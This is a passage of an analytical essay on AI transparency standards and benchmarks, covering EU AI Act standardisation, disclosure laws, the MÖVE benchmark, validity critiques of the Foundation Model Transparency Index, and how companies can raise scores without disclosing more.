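In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to speed up standards-setting by drafting text before the formal process starts. In 2025 it began a pilot of "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST writes using ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, then offers to a standards body as a starting point. Documentation of AI models and datasets was one of the first topics, and NIST published an extended outline for comment that year. Zero drafts are not binding.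 The standards body can rewrite them and still has to hold its votes, so the pilot mainly saves a working group time on the first draft. It also lets people influence that draft without joining a committee.

### The European committee

European standards on AI can have much more legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission has asked it for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Commission approves such a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law.

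The standards are late. The Commission first set a deadline of April 2025, according to a Council of the EU timeline, then moved it to August 2026, when the rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply. In November 2025, with the standards still unfinished, the Commission proposed postponing those rules.

By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to the Luxembourg data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026). The published documents included a standard on quality management for the AI Act, but the transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, was still in development.

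The committee has changed which part of its planned standard covers transparency. An early draft combined transparency with logging and human oversight. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a project record from March 2026, grouped it only with human oversight, and by July it had its own part. The logging part reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, and DIN (2026) took comments on the human oversight part until 7 October.

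The public may not notice much difference when the transparency standard arrives, because the main duty for high-risk systems is to inform the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A hospital, for example, should learn how to operate a diagnostic tool safely and what its limits are, but its patients won't necessarily see that information. The standard also won't decide what OpenAI or Meta must say about training data, because the rules for general-purpose models are in a different part of the law.

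The Commission also considered using an existing international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's requirement on quality management. It decided that the standard was unsuitable because its objectives and concept of risk differ from the Act's. IBM's certification against the standard is still evidence about how it manages AI, but it wouldn't create a presumption that IBM meets that part of the Act.

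### Speeding up

In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC took unusual steps to save time. They stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. They also moved the final drafting of some late standards to small groups of experts who were already active. If national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can now publish it without a final vote.

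The enquiry is still open to everyone. But CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that when the two bodies skip the final vote, they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a patients' group points out that a requirement is too vague to check, the committee could agree and still publish it unchanged, and companies could then rely on it until the revision. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary. Critics quoted by the law firm CMS say the measures weaken the principle of consensus, which is one of the main reasons for using a standards body.

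### Who takes part

Outsiders cannot easily find out who writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The group said that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that it has no official statistics on who the members represent. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation unless it is in the official minutes or they have consent. The European Ombudsman quotes the Commission's earlier explanation that the minutes themselves can't be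 widely shared because of data protection and copyright.

The Commission did cite one figure, from a questionnaire on the committee's members that the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. This figure and the complaint could both be right, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The complaint also demands that consultants name their clients. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the most text. Five engineers whose employer pays them to draft full-time could easily have more influence than ten academics who attend occasional meetings.

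The EU pays for some groups to take part. Its average annual grants, for all standardisation work and not just AI, are:

| Organisation | Interest it represents | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

That comes to about €4.2 million a year, spread over every subject from toys to lifts. All four follow JTC 21, and Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. ECOS seems to monitor the work without joining the technical discussions. This could be a problem for environmental disclosure, because the committee is writing a standard for evaluating the environmental impact of AI systems.

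The Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. That is a good argument for involving them, but not for keeping their names secret. After reading the Commission's reply, the European Ombudsman wrote that important issues remained, particularly public access to agendas and minutes and the composition of the committee.

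### Paywalls

The 45-page ISO/IEC 12792 costs 181 Swiss francs. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, although public enquiries on drafts are meant to get comments from as many people as possible. IEEE 7001 is free, as are the Foundation Model Transparency Index and most other benchmarks.

Public access to standards that support EU law has improved. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this only for standards it has already cited in the Official Journal, so in its view outsiders have no such right to the text while a committee is still deciding what the standard will require.

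### What standards are good for

The strongest argument for standards is that they can settle definitions, such as whether a carbon figure covers failed experiments. A committee that includes both engineers and environmental groups is a reasonable place to decide such questions. A definition with broad agreement is also harder for a company to dismiss than one from a university team. If the text is precise, an independent assessor can check whether a company meets the standard without asking the committee what it meant.

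Standards are a poor way to decide what developers should disclose about a technology that changes every few months. The 2025 index added questions on synthetic data and agent protocols within a year of the previous edition. A standard begun at the same time would probably still be in a working group. Standards also have less broad consent than they appear to, because most people affected by AI will never join a committee. In the Geneva hospital study, *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, patients, students and staff spent their last workshop judging 151 specific ways of providing transparency, and accepted 79 of them without changes. This suggests that ordinary users could contribute to a standard if someone organised their participation.

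It would make sense for benchmark designers to try out new questions and for standards bodies to set the units and methods once people know which questions are worth asking. This is already happening to some extent with the law.

### What the law requires, and who sees it

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

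One duty is to publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's template for this summary is more demanding than the 2025 index in one respect. It requires large developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected data from, by amount of content, while the index requires only the five largest sources of each kind. The summaries are public, so outsiders can check them. In AIAL's assessments, which are the best evidence on compliance so far, none of the summaries for recent OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral models got higher than a C+.

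Another duty is to keep technical documentation. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, on which developers have to give the number of parameters and the amount of computation to at least two significant figures, and the energy used in training in megawatt-hours. If a developer can't estimate the energy because its computing provider won't supply the information, it can enter "N/A" and state what is missing.

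A completed form would cover many of the questions on which companies score worst, but developers don't have to publish it. They provide some of the information to companies that build on their models, and the rest to the EU's AI Office or national authorities when those bodies ask for it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how well developers have filled in their forms.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places extra duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that covers its intended uses, summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets.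 Companies send reports of serious safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models they use internally, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't require a description of the training data, but a separate Californian law requires a brief public one.

A third route is voluntary. In 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries' code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Organisations answer the same questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Nobody scores the answers, and companies are free to give vague ones.

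| Route | Public | Only for authorities or business customers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Summary of training data | Technical documentation, including computing power and energy |
| EU, high-risk systems | Some basic details in a register | Instructions for deployers; technical documentation for authorities |
| California, large frontier developers | Risk framework; report on each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
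| Hiroshima Process | All answers | Nothing |

Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. Some of this is justified. A regulator can see trade secrets without revealing them to competitors, and can demand more detail if an answer looks wrong. An incident report might also describe a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet. Private disclosure could therefore produce more accurate information than a public index. But it only helps the public if the regulator has enough staff to read the documents and is willing to act on them, and the public has little way of checking either. It also doesn't help a researcher or a business choosing between models.

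### A benchmark made from a legal form

The German benchmark MÖVE uses the EU's form to measure what AI developers disclose publicly. Dalerci and colleagues took 20 questions from the parts of the form that the AI Office can request, and added one on whether the developer had signed the Code. They then looked for answers on developers' websites, in model cards and in technical papers. Each answer earns 2 points if it is clear and verifiable, 1 if it is partial and 0 if it is missing, for a maximum total of 42.

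The researchers scored two questions more leniently than the form specifies. Read strictly, the question on a model's authenticity would require evidence such as a published digital fingerprint of its files, which makes little sense for a model that people can use only through an API. The researchers gave full marks wherever the context made the answer clear. This was fairer to the developers, but nearly every model then scored close to the maximum on both questions, so those scores don't help much to distinguish models.

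Two people marked the answers, and so did an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent disagreed with the people on about 224 of the 819 answers (27.4%), and a team member reviewed each of these. Dalerci and colleagues don't report how often the two people agreed, or how often the agent was right when it disagreed with them.

The 39 models averaged 26.9 points, or 64%:

| Subject | Questions | Average |
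|---|---|---|
| Architecture and properties | 3 | 97.0% |
| Model identification | 4 | 93.6% |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 81.2% |
| Use and deployment | 3 | 54.3% |
| Training and data | 4 | 48.4% |
| Computing power and energy | 3 | 11.5% |
| Signature of the Code | 1 | 46.2% |

Apertus 70B, from the Swiss consortium that released its data and code, came first with 38. Its developers had designed it with the AI Act in mind. The smaller Apertus 8B came second with 32, and eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft tied for third with 31. A Mistral model modified by Nous Research came last with 18. Groups that modify another developer's model often describe their own changes but not the original model's data or computing power, which they may not know.

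For 38 of the 39 models, the researchers found no answer to the question of which types of AI system the model is suitable for, such as decision support or surveillance. This was the worst result for any single question. Developers usually market these models as good for almost anything, so they may think a list of suitable systems is pointless. The list would be more useful to a civil servant deciding whether a chatbot model is a sensible choice for assessing benefit claims.

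A low score doesn't show that a developer has broken the law. The AI Office may have received energy figures that the public has never seen, and many of the 39 models are old enough to have until 2027 to comply. Dalerci and colleagues score publications against a form meant for regulators, so they measure public disclosure, which the law mostly doesn't require. This is still reasonable to measure, since the form shows that the EU considers the information relevant and possible to provide.

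Dalerci and colleagues note that their results match those of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which also found that companies disclose little about training data and computing power. The two instruments are not fully independent. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the index, was a vice-chair of the working group that wrote the Code's transparency chapter, and Wan and colleagues say that policymakers drew on the 2023 index for the AI Act's transparency requirements. The overlap in subjects between the form and the index is therefore unsurprising. The two teams' agreement about how little companies publish is more meaningful, because each team looked for the evidence itself.

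People who have tested a set of questions know which wordings companies can evade, so having them help write the law is mostly a good thing. But an omission in the index could spread to the law, and from there to every benchmark based on the law.

MÖVE can also help to answer whether signing the Code makes a developer more open. Dalerci and colleagues report that models from signatories scored slightly higher on average, by 27.6 points to 26.3. Wan and colleagues found a small difference in the same direction on their index, mostly because signatories disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. However, MÖVE gives every signatory two points just for signing. Removing that question reverses the result:

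| | Signatories (18 models) | Others (21 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Published total, out of 42 | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| Total without the question on signing, out of 40 | 25.6 | 26.3 |

The remaining difference is too small to show that signing makes developers less open. The other group also contains more open-weight models, whose developers tend to publish more about how they built them. But there is no sign here that the Code has led its signatories to tell the public more about data or energy. Signing the transparency chapter commits them to having the documentation ready for the AI Office and their business customers, which they can do without publishing the form.

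## Whether the scores measure transparency

Two careful scorers would agree on every point MÖVE gives for signing the EU's Code of Practice, but that doesn't make those points a good measure of transparency. Their construct validity, the degree to which they capture the concept they are meant to measure, is in doubt.

Esposito and Zhang have an equation for tests of AI capability that helps to separate the two problems. With transparency in place of capability, and slightly simplified, it is:

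published score = transparency + systematic bias + random error

Having two people mark every answer reduces random error but not bias, because two people who apply the same bad rule will agree.

Researchers look for bias in four main ways, which are easiest to see with a school exam in French:

1. Coverage: the exam should test speaking and listening as well as vocabulary.
2. Agreement: pupils who do well should also do well on other French exams.
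3. Separation: the exam shouldn't mainly measure something else, such as how fast pupils write.
4. Consequences: using the exam should lead to people speaking better French, and not to schools dropping conversation so that they can drill exam questions.

### The 2023 critique

The most detailed criticism of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's coverage appeared in October 2023, the same month as the first edition. Nathan Lambert and three co-authors published it through EleutherAI. They argue that the index really measures how well a company has documented a commercial product. Their main example is BLOOM-Z, a research model that lost marks because its developer did not report how many people it affected.

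BLOOM-Z scored 53 out of 100, going by the 32-point rise that *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports for the same entry. The critics marked it again and got 85%. They had several kinds of complaint:

- The index team had missed published information. It gave 0 for disclosing who owned the computers, although the BLOOM-Z paper contains the answer.
- The team didn't accept the model's licence as a statement of who may use it and for what. The critics think this cost at least seven points.
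- More than ten questions made no sense for a research model. One was about the share of applications in each market sector, which nobody can count once anyone is free to download the weights.
- Several questions assumed that the developer stores or sells users' data. BLOOM-Z lost points on seven of these, although no company runs it as a service.

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), an earlier version of the critique, also objects to the questions on data workers' pay and location. A small group of named researchers had done the data work for BLOOM-Z, so answering the pay question would have meant publishing individuals' salaries.

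Unsuitable questions can't explain the whole difference between 53 and 85. If BLOOM-Z had scored 0 on 20 such questions, dropping them would raise its score to 53 out of 80, or 66%. Giving it all 20 points instead would bring the score to only 73. The critics must therefore also have changed many marks on questions that did apply.

They had an interest in doing so. All four critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, which they disclosed, and three of the BLOOM-Z paper's 19 authors were affiliated with EleutherAI. Their knowledge of the project probably helped them find documents that the index team had missed, but it also gave them a reason to mark generously. BLOOM-Z scores 87% in the earlier version, so their rescoring wasn't completely stable. I would trust their specific corrections, which anyone can check, more than their total.

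The 2024 edition helps test the claim that the index is unfair to research models, because it used the same 100 questions. The highest scorer was StarCoder, an open model from a scientific collaboration that Hugging Face and ServiceNow supported. It earned 85 points, including all 32 for data, computing power and other inputs. Research projects could evidently score well if someone answered every question. BLOOM-Z's team never had to write a report answering them, because in 2023 the index team searched for the evidence itself.

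### What counts as transparency

Much of the dispute is about what "transparency" means. Lambert takes it to mean "openness in good faith". The critics say that machine learning researchers consider a project transparent if it releases its data, model and evaluation procedures. By their count, a project that concentrated on releasing these could score as low as 30% on the 2023 index. GPT-4 scored 48%, including half the points for methods and basic properties, even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. The critics think an index for researchers would have given it 0.

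If transparency means being able to check and rebuild a model, the 2023 index fails badly on coverage. But most transparency benchmarks use a broader meaning, and by that meaning the index was right to include policies and terms of use. The critics are more convincing when they argue that these items make up too large a share of the index.

The index team replied that a developer with open weights could earn points on six indicators, including a change log and a policy for retiring old versions. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are private, had earned five of the six, so releasing the weights was worth one extra point.

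On user data, the team said it would give points to any developer that stated it didn't store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny every possible accusation in advance. The 2024 edition defends the requirement because explicit answers let others reproduce the scores. Requiring explicit statements makes scoring more consistent, but a developer can lose points for leaving out something obvious.

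The critics also object to how the questions weight different subjects. The 2023 index asked separately whether a developer described its model's limitations, demonstrated them and had a third party evaluate them. These are three levels of one answer, so limitations counted up to three times. The critics estimate that common parts of the research process counted from one to about seven times. They object partly because the team never explained this choice, which is fair, because readers can't dispute weights they don't know about.

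### What the 2025 edition changed

The 2025 revision met several of these objections, although Wan and colleagues mostly explain the changes by what they learned from earlier editions and from companies:

| Objection in 2023 | 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| The index judges research projects as if they were services | Scores only companies |
| Developers that rent computers may not know their energy use | Gives the point for explaining what is missing and who has it |
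| There is no agreed way to evaluate "trustworthiness" | Merges these questions into those on risk |
| Developers lose a point for not reporting government inquiries, even if they had none | Drops the question |
| Readers can't see how much companies' replies changed the scores | Publishes the average change |
| No reliable method exists for detecting AI-written text | Keeps a question on detection |
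| Releasing weights and data earns only three points | Still gives one point for weights and two for access to data or replicating it |
| Scorers' disagreements should appear as error bars | Publishes an agreement rate, but no error bars |
| One total encourages developers to chase the score | Keeps the total |

The team responded to the complaint about research models by excluding them. This avoids scoring them unfairly, but readers can no longer compare fully open projects with the companies. MÖVE does include such projects, and the Swiss consortium's larger Apertus model ranked first there.

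Wan and colleagues thank Lambert and two other outside researchers for reviewing the 2025 indicators. The team evidently sought advice from one of its harshest critics, though that doesn't mean he endorses the result. The revised index is a reasonable measure of how much companies disclose about their models and practices, but it is still a poor measure of whether outsiders can verify what they are told.

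### Comparing indexes

Instruments that measure the same thing should rank companies in a similar order. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, proposes this test for the AI Pluralism Index, which assesses how far the people affected by AI can influence it. Transparency is one of the index's four equally weighted parts, along with participation, inclusivity and accountability. Mushkani expects the transparency part to correlate with other transparency indexes without matching them completely, but gives no correlation figures.

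The pilot scores still allow a rough comparison. The table also includes grades from a summer 2025 assessment of companies' safety practices by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI.

| Company | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Pluralism Index (0–1) | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 0.20 | C+ |
| Google | 41 | 0.15–0.17 | C− |
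| OpenAI | 35 | 0.32 | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | – | F |
| Meta | 31 | about 0.14 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | about 0.14 | – |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.15–0.17 | – |
| xAI | 14 | – | D |

One way to compare two rankings is to take every pair of companies and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. Leaving out ties, the transparency and pluralism indexes agree on 9 of 13 pairs. The transparency index and the safety grades agree on 11 of 14. Unrelated rankings would agree on about half. Both results are higher than that, but six companies per comparison are too few to show much.

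The pluralism scores are also very uncertain. OpenAI's 0.32 is an average over only the 40% or so of indicators for which Mushkani found evidence. Scoring the rest as zeros would lower it to 0.13, and giving them full marks would raise it to 0.73. For Anthropic, with evidence on about 28% of indicators, the same calculation gives a range of 0.06 to 0.78. OpenAI's lead could easily disappear if more evidence turned up.

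Mushkani recommends publishing the whole range, which makes sense for pluralism because a company that says nothing about consulting the public may still consult it. Scoring is easier for a transparency index because it measures disclosure itself. If scorers have searched properly and found nothing, they can give a zero without guessing what the company does in private.

In other comparisons, too, a company's standing varies with the instrument. Writer came second on the 2025 index but near the bottom in Reuel and colleagues' study of social-impact reporting. Mistral came third from last on the index, but AIAL graded its training-data summary about as highly as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. These instruments cover different subjects, models and dates, so their results needn't agree, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge how open a company is in general.

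Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social records. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, averaging 0.54. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same quality differently, 38% to agencies including different qualities, and 6% to agencies weighting qualities differently. If AI transparency benchmarks disagree for similar reasons, agreeing on what counts as disclosing, say, energy use will matter more than arguing about weights.

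### Safety, size and effort

The agreement with the safety grades raises a different worry, that the transparency index might be measuring safety or general corporate competence. Some overlap is unavoidable because the Future of Life Institute relies heavily on what companies publish and grades them partly on sharing information. DeepSeek, the clearest exception, got an F for safety but outscored Meta and xAI on transparency, partly because of what it disclosed about its computing power.

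The 2025 scores don't show that the index favours large companies, as critics feared in 2023 because such companies can pay people to write documentation. Wan and colleagues scored six companies they list as established technology firms and seven they list as start-ups. The established firms average 41.0 and the start-ups 40.4, and the median of both groups is 35. Counting xAI as a start-up would widen the gap to 46.4 against 37.1, mostly because IBM would then count for more in the average of the five remaining established firms. Writer and AI21 Labs scored far higher than Google and Amazon, which are much larger companies.

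Effort is harder to separate from transparency. Wan and colleagues say that scores depend considerably on how much work companies put into the process. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the team's example answers. IBM also disclosed a great deal of real information, so formatting alone doesn't explain its score of 95. But another company with the same facts scattered across its website would probably score lower.

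### Who writes the report

The largest threat to comparisons between companies is the 29-point gap in 2025 between those that wrote their own reports and those that didn't. The gap may exist because writing a report leads a company to disclose things it had never published, or because companies that agree to write one are already more open.

On the six indicators that require something public, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5, so their lead looked much smaller. But every company published two of the six items, a change log and terms of use, so those two can't show any difference in willingness. On the other four (training code, open weights, visible intermediate text and documentation for responsible use), the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, or 65% and 38% of the points. That gap of about 27 percentage points is almost as large as the gap on the full index.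 Four indicators are too few to settle the matter, but prior willingness may explain more than the original comparison suggests.

The results for data, computing power and other inputs point the other way. On 59% of those indicators, only companies that wrote reports earned any points, compared with 17% of indicators about the model itself and 22% of those about what happens after release. Information about inputs is often unavailable unless the company volunteers it. But IBM was the only company to earn every point in this domain, so the 59% partly reflects its unusual score.

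The best evidence comes from 2024, when all 14 developers wrote reports and the team recorded which information was new. New disclosures raised their scores by an average of 14.2 points. If reports had a similar effect in 2025, they would account for about half of the 29-point gap. The rest would come from how willing the companies already were to disclose information and from other differences between them.

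The score's validity depends on how it is used. Stanford CRFM publishes the reports, so a fact that first appears in one is as available to the public as a fact in a model card. IBM's score therefore fairly describes what outsiders can now learn about Granite, but it is less useful for predicting how open IBM would be without being asked. The 2024 edition handled this well by showing how much of each developer's score came from new information.

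### The fall from 58 to 40.69

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented that year's results as bad news for the whole industry. The average score had fallen by about 17 points in a year, but the companies scored, the questions and the method of gathering evidence had all changed.

The effect of changing the companies is easy to calculate. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions went from 55.3 to 49.2. Of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The fall therefore breaks down like this:

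| Source of the fall | Points |
|---|---|
| Higher-scoring developers left | 2.6 |
| Lower-scoring companies joined | 8.5 |
| Anthropic and Mistral scored less, without writing reports | 4.7 |
| The seven companies that wrote reports both times scored less | 1.4 |
| Total | 17.2 |

Nearly two-thirds of the fall came from scoring different companies. Among the seven that wrote reports both times, the average fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1. Within this group, IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the average for the other five fell from 54.4 to 42.4.

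The new questions make even these figures uncertain. Stanford CRFM says it made several indicators stricter, but it also made others easier. Nobody knows what the companies would have scored in 2025 on the old questions. For future editions, the team could measure the effect of such changes by scoring a few companies' answers under both the old and new rules. Older indexes have had the same difficulty. The Human Development Index changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because of academic criticism, and it remains popular even though the changes make its editions harder to compare.

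The individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline than the average. Nine indicators stayed exactly the same throughout, and Wan and colleagues compared companies' answers to them over time. They found, for example, that AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing its data size and OpenAI had stopped disclosing its computing provider. Meta gave the number of chips it used for Llama 2 (16,000), but only the total chip-hours for Llama 4. Amazon described how it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models, but said it didn't publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models.

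The OpenAI example may not be an exact match, because the indicator is called "hardware owner" in the 2024 list and "compute provider" in the 2025 list, but the new name probably doesn't explain the missing answer. Meta and OpenAI also published less about some topics that the revised questions cover. Meta described the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 in a technical report, but released no such report for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how it warned, suspended and banned users who broke its rules, but included very little about enforcement in the o3 system card.

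In most of these cases the old information is still public, but the companies didn't provide the equivalent for their newer models. That is a loss for people using the newer models, who will soon be nearly everyone.

These are examples, and Wan and colleagues don't count how many answers got better or worse across all nine unchanged indicators and nine returning companies. That count would need only 81 comparisons and would be much stronger evidence than the average. There was also some progress, as eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study had found that, of 16 companies that promised the US government to secure their models, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

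I think several of the most important companies became less transparent, but the industry as a whole didn't become 17 points less transparent. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic averaged 52 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Far more people use their models than IBM's, so the decline probably matters more to the public than the small change among the seven companies suggests.

### Whether higher scores do any good

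The index gets companies to disclose more. Every developer in the 2024 edition disclosed something new, and AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 while taking part. Some developers said they took part because customers were asking about transparency.

It's much less clear that these disclosures help anyone. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 edition tests whether buyers with access to the reports choose more suitable models, or whether companies with higher scores cause less harm. The 2024 edition ends with the hope that progress on transparency will "demonstrably translate to better societal outcomes".

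The closest evidence comes from other fields. The 2024 edition cites Lauren Kogen's study of Ranking Digital Rights, which scored 26 large technology companies on their privacy and free expression policies. Kogen read internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the ranking clearly had an influence. But such interviews are better evidence that people used a ranking than that the companies' users ended up better off.

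An audit of face recognition gives stronger evidence of a real improvement. In 2017 researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse on some demographic groups than on others. A year later, a second audit found that all three had reduced these differences considerably. Two systems that the first audit hadn't covered, from Amazon and Kairos, had differences as large as those of the original three in 2017. This comparison makes it more likely that the first audit caused the improvement.

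However, those researchers tested how well the systems worked, so a company could improve its result only by fixing its system (or by somehow detecting the test). By contrast, a company can improve its transparency score without changing its model. The 2024 edition made a similar comparison and found that the eight developers that had been scored before averaged only about one point more than the six newcomers. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the newcomers also knew about the index and had written reports.

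An index can also do harm. The critics worried that the question on detecting AI-written text would encourage companies to promote detectors that don't work. But OpenAI's only new disclosure in 2024 was that it had withdrawn its text detector for inaccuracy and couldn't detect GPT-4's writing, and its score rose by one point. That disclosure was useful to anyone who might accuse a student of cheating because of a detector's result.

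Researchers could test usefulness directly without much difficulty. They could ask two groups of procurement officers to choose a model for the same task, give only one group the transparency reports, and check which group more often noticed a serious limitation. A third group could receive only the total scores. If it did no better than the group given nothing, that would be a good reason to publish the answers more prominently than the ranking.

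## How a developer can raise its score without informing anyone

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." EleutherAI cited the law in its criticism of the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, predicting that companies would raise their scores without becoming more transparent.

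If an index publishes its checklist, a developer can raise its score by favoring the facts on the list. Suppose outsiders could reasonably want 1,000 facts about a developer's model, and the index checks 100 of them. A developer that discloses 400 facts without looking at the checklist will earn about 40 points. If it then reads the checklist and publishes 40 more facts that are on it, its score doubles to about 80, but the share of facts it discloses rises only from 40% to 44%. If it also stops publishing 40 facts that aren't on the list, it keeps the higher score and discloses no more facts than it did at the start.

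A secret checklist would prevent this, but then companies wouldn't know what to disclose and nobody could check the marks.

### Cheap ways to gain points

The simplest method is to write something vague that still meets the rule. The stricter 2025 rules excluded the worst cases. AI21 Labs, for example, got no points for saying that its computing providers have "active sustainability and carbon offset programs". But a company can still become less precise without losing a point. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google chips. For its newer model, it said only that it had used about 1,500 processors of three types, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. Wan and colleagues note that this did not change the score, even though readers cannot tell how many of the Nvidia chips were the much faster H100s.

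On some indicators, a developer can earn the point by explaining that it doesn't have the information or that a contract forbids disclosing it. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers, but developers negotiate their own contracts. One that didn't want to reveal what it pays for news articles could ask the publisher for a confidentiality clause, then cite it to earn the point. It could also avoid asking a contractor what its data labelers earn, then say it doesn't have the information.

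Some indicators take much less work to satisfy than others. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes disclosure about usage policies as a "relatively light lift", because companies mostly have to say whether they have a policy and how they enforce it. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the average score for policies on model behaviour rose from 23% to 69%, while the average for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. In 2025 every company earned four points for its terms of use, its change log and its rules on who may use the model and for what. Those four made up more than a quarter of Midjourney's 14 points, and Midjourney earned nothing for data, computing power or other inputs. Companies have legal reasons to publish terms of use anyway, so this isn't necessarily gaming, but a low score can reflect almost no disclosure about the model.

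A developer can sometimes raise its score more by choosing a favourable model than by changing any single answer. If a company has an open research model that would score 80 and a popular chatbot that would score 25, it can gain 55 points by naming the research model as its flagship. Under the guidance, a company should preferably name its most capable and influential model, but in 2024 Microsoft and Mistral named small models with open weights, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral had already released a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, and Microsoft's best-known AI product, Copilot, ran on OpenAI's models. Neither choice proves bad faith, since Phi-2 was at least Microsoft's own model. In 2023 the index team chose the models, which may have lowered a developer's score. EleutherAI complained that the team had scored BLOOM-Z instead of the same project's main model, BLOOM, which its developers had built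 partly to demonstrate transparency.

Companies can also share information privately instead of publishing it and still get some credit. One indicator in the 2025 index gives a point for disclosing which outside parties a company has contracted to evaluate its model's risks. Five companies earned the point, but from this disclosure the public learns only who evaluated the model, not what they found. Another indicator gives a point if a third party has direct access to the training data. That access could lead to a useful public report or only to a confidential memo to the company.

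### Transparency-washing

Transparency-washing means using visible disclosure to deflect scrutiny from what a company hasn't disclosed or changed. EleutherAI's critique repeats a description by the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute (2021), who wrote that a focus on transparency can act as an "obfuscation and redirection" from questions about technology companies' power and policies.

Transparency-washing, unlike vague writing, can consist entirely of accurate and useful statements. For example, a company might publish a detailed report on its energy use just as journalists start asking about conditions for its data workers. Its score would deservedly rise, because it had disclosed more about energy. No index can detect from the report alone that it diverts attention from the workers, because that depends on when the company publishes the report and how it uses it.

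EleutherAI warned that the index gave companies a rubric for transparency-washing, because they could score 82 by copying one another's practices. That figure is the number of indicators that at least one company had met in 2023. In 2025 a company that matched the best disclosure on every indicator would have scored at least 97, but it would have had to reveal its data sources, computing power and costs, as IBM did. Most outsiders would welcome that information, so copying is less worrying than the warning suggests.

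### Declining to take part

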